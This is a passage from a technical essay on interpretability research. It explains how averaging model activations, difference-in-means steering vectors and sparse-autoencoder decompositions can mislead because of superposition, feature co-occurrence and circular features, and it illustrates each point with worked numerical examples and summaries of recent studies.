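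Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, because random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of only about 0.016 in size. But a real model has many more features for each one to overlap with. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derived an upper bound on the side effects of changing one feature. The bound grows with the sum of that feature's squared overlaps with all the others. For N directions in d dimensions, this sum averages at least N/d − 1. The average is exactly 0.5 in the triangle, and at least 27 in the sparse autoencoder they used with Gemma 2 2B, which has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. If the overlaps were spread evenly, each would be only about 0.02, so the large total effect would consist of tiny effects on many features. Later layers might filter out such small changes.

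Real overlaps are less even. To reduce them, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf trained the autoencoder with a penalty on overlap and then fine-tuned Gemma around it. The model solved school mathematics problems about as well as before, and its features became easier to change one at a time. In a problem about Mike, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the right answer. However, the fine-tuned Gemma is not the model most researchers want to explain.

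### Interference that only the average has

Superposition works in the toy models because they can filter out interference. For example, two features might have directions with a cosine of 0.3, and each might be active on 10% of prompts at strength 5, never together. The first feature's readout is 5 when it is active and 1.5 when the second is active, so a threshold of 2 separates the two cases. In the mean activation, each feature has a coefficient of 0.5, so the first feature's readout is 0.5 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.65. No threshold can separate the signal from the interference in that sum, and since 0.65 is below 2, the original threshold would remove the feature.

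Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap is a poor measure of interference because it ignores how often features are active together. They define the effective interference between two features as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between their directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. For the two features above, πᵢⱼ is zero, so the effective interference is zero too. But the corresponding term in the squared length of the mean is

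ρᵢⱼ · (mean strength of i) · (mean strength of j) = 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.075

This doesn't depend on whether the features are ever active together. Averaging can therefore create an interaction that doesn't occur on any prompt.

The worst case is a pair of features with opposite directions. If one is active at strength 2 on half of the prompts and the other is active at strength 2 on the other half, every activation has length 2 but the mean is zero. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues produced such pairs when they had fewer dimensions than features, and tended to pair features that never occurred together. A researcher who averages over prompts with mutually exclusive properties may therefore lose both properties.

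By contrast, the toy models placed features that occur together at right angles where possible. In one experiment, a model had to represent 20 features in ten dimensions. The features were split into two groups of ten, and those in the same group were always active together. The model gave each group ten nearly perpendicular directions. If language models do the same, then averaging over prompts of one narrow kind should cause little interference, but subtracting the averages for two kinds of prompt could still mix overlapping features.

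Costa and Tolooshams tested their measure on sparse autoencoders that they trained on Pythia 160M. In the most constrained versions, overlap across the whole dictionary increased during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. The autoencoders had selectively reduced overlap among features that were active together. In versions with separate encoder and decoder weights, the absolute values of the interactions between features added up to 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstructed activations. Many of these interactions were positive, so those features reinforced one another.

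### When overlap is useful

This kind of reinforcement can help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. An autoencoder could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better on real passages, because words such as the band members' surnames had directions that overlapped with that of "Beatles" and raised its readout. Other words in the passage improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles".

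This means a purer steering vector may not always be better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directions for "Beatles", "Lennon" and "McCartney" each add 0.3 to the "Beatles" readout, which must exceed 0.6 to activate the feature. All three together give 0.9, which is enough, but the two surnames give only 0.6 and "Beatles" alone gives 0.3. A difference in means from passages about the band would contain all three directions and could activate the feature. A cleaned vector with only the "Beatles" direction would need to be more than twice as strong to do so. Prieto and colleagues didn't test steering, so this remains a prediction.

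Averaging can also cancel helpful overlap. In their autoencoders, "December" raised the readout of "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled when added together. An average over texts from every month would therefore lose most of the increase from "December".

### Polysemantic neurons under mean ablation

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and its mean combines those responses into one number. Suppose neuron A outputs 5 for poetry and for dice, neuron B outputs 5 for poetry and for cooking, and both output 0 otherwise. A later neuron detects poetry by firing when A + B is greater than 7. A researcher replaces A with its average over a dataset with equal numbers of prompts about poetry, dice, cooking and other topics, which is 2.5. A + B is then 7.5 for both poetry and cooking, so the later neuron also fires on cooking.

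| Prompt | A | B | A + B before ablation | A + B after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Dice | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cooking | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The model still detects poetry, so a test on poems would suggest that A isn't needed. But it now also detects poetry in recipes. On prompts about dice, A's output is halved, which would affect any later neuron that uses A to detect dice. On all other prompts, A sends a signal that is normally absent.

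The reference distribution determines which of these effects a researcher can observe. If the researcher averages over poems alone, A stays at 5 and its contribution to poetry doesn't change. Setting A to zero gives 5 for poetry, so the detector stops working. Averaging over general text, where poetry and dice are both rare, gives a mean close to zero, so it has almost the same effect. None of these ablations removes one of the neuron's uses and leaves the other intact.

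The same problem affects differences in means. If the positive prompts are poems and the negative ones describe dice games, neuron A has the same mean in both sets. Its entry in the difference vector is therefore zero, even though the model uses it to detect both.

### Averages of points on a circle

So far each feature has had a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. If day k is at angle 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1, its position is

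(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The seven positions add up to zero, so an average over prompts about all seven days keeps only what the days have in common. Averages over only some of the days can be more misleading.

| Prompts averaged, in equal numbers | Distance from centre | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | Monday |
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.90 | Halfway between them |
| Monday and Wednesday | 0.62 | Tuesday |
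| Monday and Thursday | 0.22 | Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday |
| All seven days | 0 | None |

Engels and colleagues also showed that the circle affects the models' answers. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the two-dimensional circle. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, which kept what the questions had in common. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the entire activation from a question about the other day.

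*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little evidence in Llama 3.1 8B that positions between two days on the circle represent times of day. An earlier observation had suggested they might, since "very late on Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday". Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Steering with a vector of the same length that separated early from late times, but pointed away from the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

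The days behaved more like seven separate states. Small changes to an activation near one of the days, or at other distances from the centre in that day's direction, had relatively little effect on later layers. Equally small changes to an activation between days had larger effects. If this also holds for averages, the mean of Monday and Wednesday prompts could act as a weak "Tuesday".

Few activations fell between days even when the day was uncertain. When a prompt put a flight "sometimes" on one day and "sometimes" on another, the activation was usually close to one of the two days' directions, but nearer the centre. Averaging over such prompts would give a point between the two days, making it look as if the model blends them when the day is uncertain.

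Gupta and colleagues also used an average to remove the effect of context. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their mean. For each text, the researchers made seven versions that differed only in the day, then subtracted the mean of the seven activations from each. This reduced the typical distance to 0.23 times the radius, so about 87% of the variance came from shifts that the context caused for all seven days alike. The centre of the circle is therefore a good estimate of what the context contributes, though it doesn't identify a day.

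Averages of geometric features are sometimes meaningful. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge the relative positions of American cities, and it learned to represent their coordinates. The mean of two cities' coordinates is the point halfway between them, which is a real location even if there is no city there. Such an average makes sense only if the values in between mean something.

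### Reading a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why a sparse autoencoder doesn't reliably list the features mixed together in a difference in means. They computed a corrigibility steering vector from 340 pairs of prompts in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and put it through an existing autoencoder for the same layer. Four of the five strongest features were the same as for a vector of zeros. The strongest had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector.

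This happened because the autoencoder's encoder adds a constant, or bias, to each feature to offset a large default component in ordinary activations. Activations on random text, for example, were strongly negative along the direction of the top feature, so its bias was +86.2. Subtracting one mean from another removes the default component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Making the steering vector longer doesn't restore the default component.

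The autoencoder also can't represent a decrease. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts, so their coefficients in the difference should be negative. The autoencoder sets them to zero or represents the decrease with other features. One feature was active on the negative prompts and rarely on the positive ones. Its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of a second feature, which was rarely active on either. Removing the first feature therefore looked like adding the second, so the autoencoder activated the second. The triangle has the same ambiguity. If the true difference were 0.6·W₁ − 0.4·W₂, an autoencoder restricted to positive coefficients would give W₁ + 0.4·W₃.

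Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. The autoencoder would then process only ordinary activations, and the differences could have either sign. But each pair would require two decompositions, both of which have errors. They left testing this to future work.

### Splitting the vector into parts

Another approach is to train an autoencoder on the differences themselves. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, took activations from answers to biomedical questions in the PubMedQA dataset and from answers to general instructions. They paired each biomedical activation with the most similar general one, subtracted the general one, and trained an autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences. About four features were active for each difference. Because the decoder had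 no constant term, it rebuilt each difference as a sum of learned directions alone. An autoencoder trained this way can learn a separate direction for a decrease in some property, which avoids one of the problems Mayne and colleagues found.

Language models then labelled the 16 directions and kept those that were relevant, distinct and well described by their labels. In layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, the four that remained concerned cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatments, research findings, and diseases. To compare them with the ordinary difference in means, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered answers to 128 general instructions. For each instruction, a language model named the most prominent new concept in the steered answers, and the researchers measured how similar these names were. A score of 1 would mean that the vector introduced the same concept every time.

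| Model and layer | Difference in means | Parts, average | Parts, lowest to highest | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.261 to 0.381 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.248 to 0.381 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.434 to 0.476 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.230 to 0.622 | 4 |

Even the least consistent part scored higher than the difference in means in every row. With the difference in means, the new concepts in Qwen ranged from mouse models and immune signalling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

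Some of this advantage comes from selection, since Hiramatsu and colleagues got part of the improvement by applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences between single pairs. The autoencoder still usually gave more usable directions and higher consistency. Narrow directions should also score higher whether or not the model uses them as separate features. One of the parts in Llama just made the model use the word "patients" often. Because several biomedical activations could share the same general partner, the average of the paired differences isn't exactly the difference in means. The parts show what kinds of contrast the data contain, but they don't add up exactly to the original vector.

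### Mean differences and the effects of intervening

Researchers also use averages to choose individual features, such as the autoencoder features whose mean activation differs most between two kinds of prompt. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that such scores generally can't determine what changing a feature will do. They give an example in which an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect.

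Adding the whole difference vector works better in this example. If the entries are (1, 1) on positive prompts and (0, 0) on negative ones, the difference in means is (1, 1), and adding it changes the output by the right amount. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to choosing single features by their mean differences than to adding the whole vector where the researcher measured it.

Guo and colleagues also split the average effect of ablating a feature into two terms. Let z be the feature's strength on a prompt and g the amount by which the output would rise per unit of z. For small effects,

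average effect of setting z to zero ≈ −(mean of z)·(mean of g) − covariance of z and g

Suppose a feature is active on 5% of prompts at strength 10, and the output depends on it only on those prompts, with g = 0.2. The mean activation is 0.5 and the mean of g is 0.01, so their product is 0.005. Ablating the feature lowers the output by 2 on those prompts, or 0.1 on average across all prompts. The covariance accounts for 95% of this effect, which a calculation from the two means would miss. In the four models that Guo and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, the covariance term was larger than the product of the means for a substantial share of the features they selected.

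Calculating the gradient on each prompt avoids this problem, because it measures g directly. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a regression of the output on the feature's activity predicted it in 17–35%. The regression did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier tokens, and those predictions counted as wrong. In most comparisons, features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by differences in class means. But gradients describe small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was usually off by more than half the actual effect.

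### Whether autoencoder features are the model's own units

The formula for the mean assumes that a model has a definite list of features. If two dictionaries both reconstruct every activation exactly, they give the same mean vector, so adding that vector has the same effect whichever dictionary is used. But the vector's coefficients in the two dictionaries can be completely different, so claims about what an average contains depend on choosing the right dictionary.

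Language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Engels and colleagues argue that this circle is a single two-dimensional feature, but a sparse autoencoder represents it with many separate directions. This gives them one reason to question whether individual autoencoder features are the right units for explaining a model's computation. They concede that they found few other clear examples, so features of this kind may be rare or just hard to find.

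Dictionaries aren't unique either. Costa and Tolooshams cite several studies in which retraining the same kind of autoencoder produced different features. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several, and a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature fails to activate where it should. Effective interference changes when features split or merge, so it describes a particular dictionary as much as the model.

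A direction can also match a real feature and still fail to detect it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy model with 22 well-represented features whose directions were known. Every feature matched a dictionary direction with a cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matches never activated when their feature was present, compared with 2 in a good one. Some failures came from pairs of features with opposite directions. A single dictionary direction matches both features in the pair, but it activates for only one because its activation can't be negative. Steering along it still worked for the other feature once Bal accounted for the sign.

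Bal then tested an autoencoder for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. Only seven had a close enough match, and one of those matches never activated for its concept. A few dictionary directions were also the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. So if a researcher labels an average activation by its nearest dictionary direction, the label may reflect a quirk of the dictionary.
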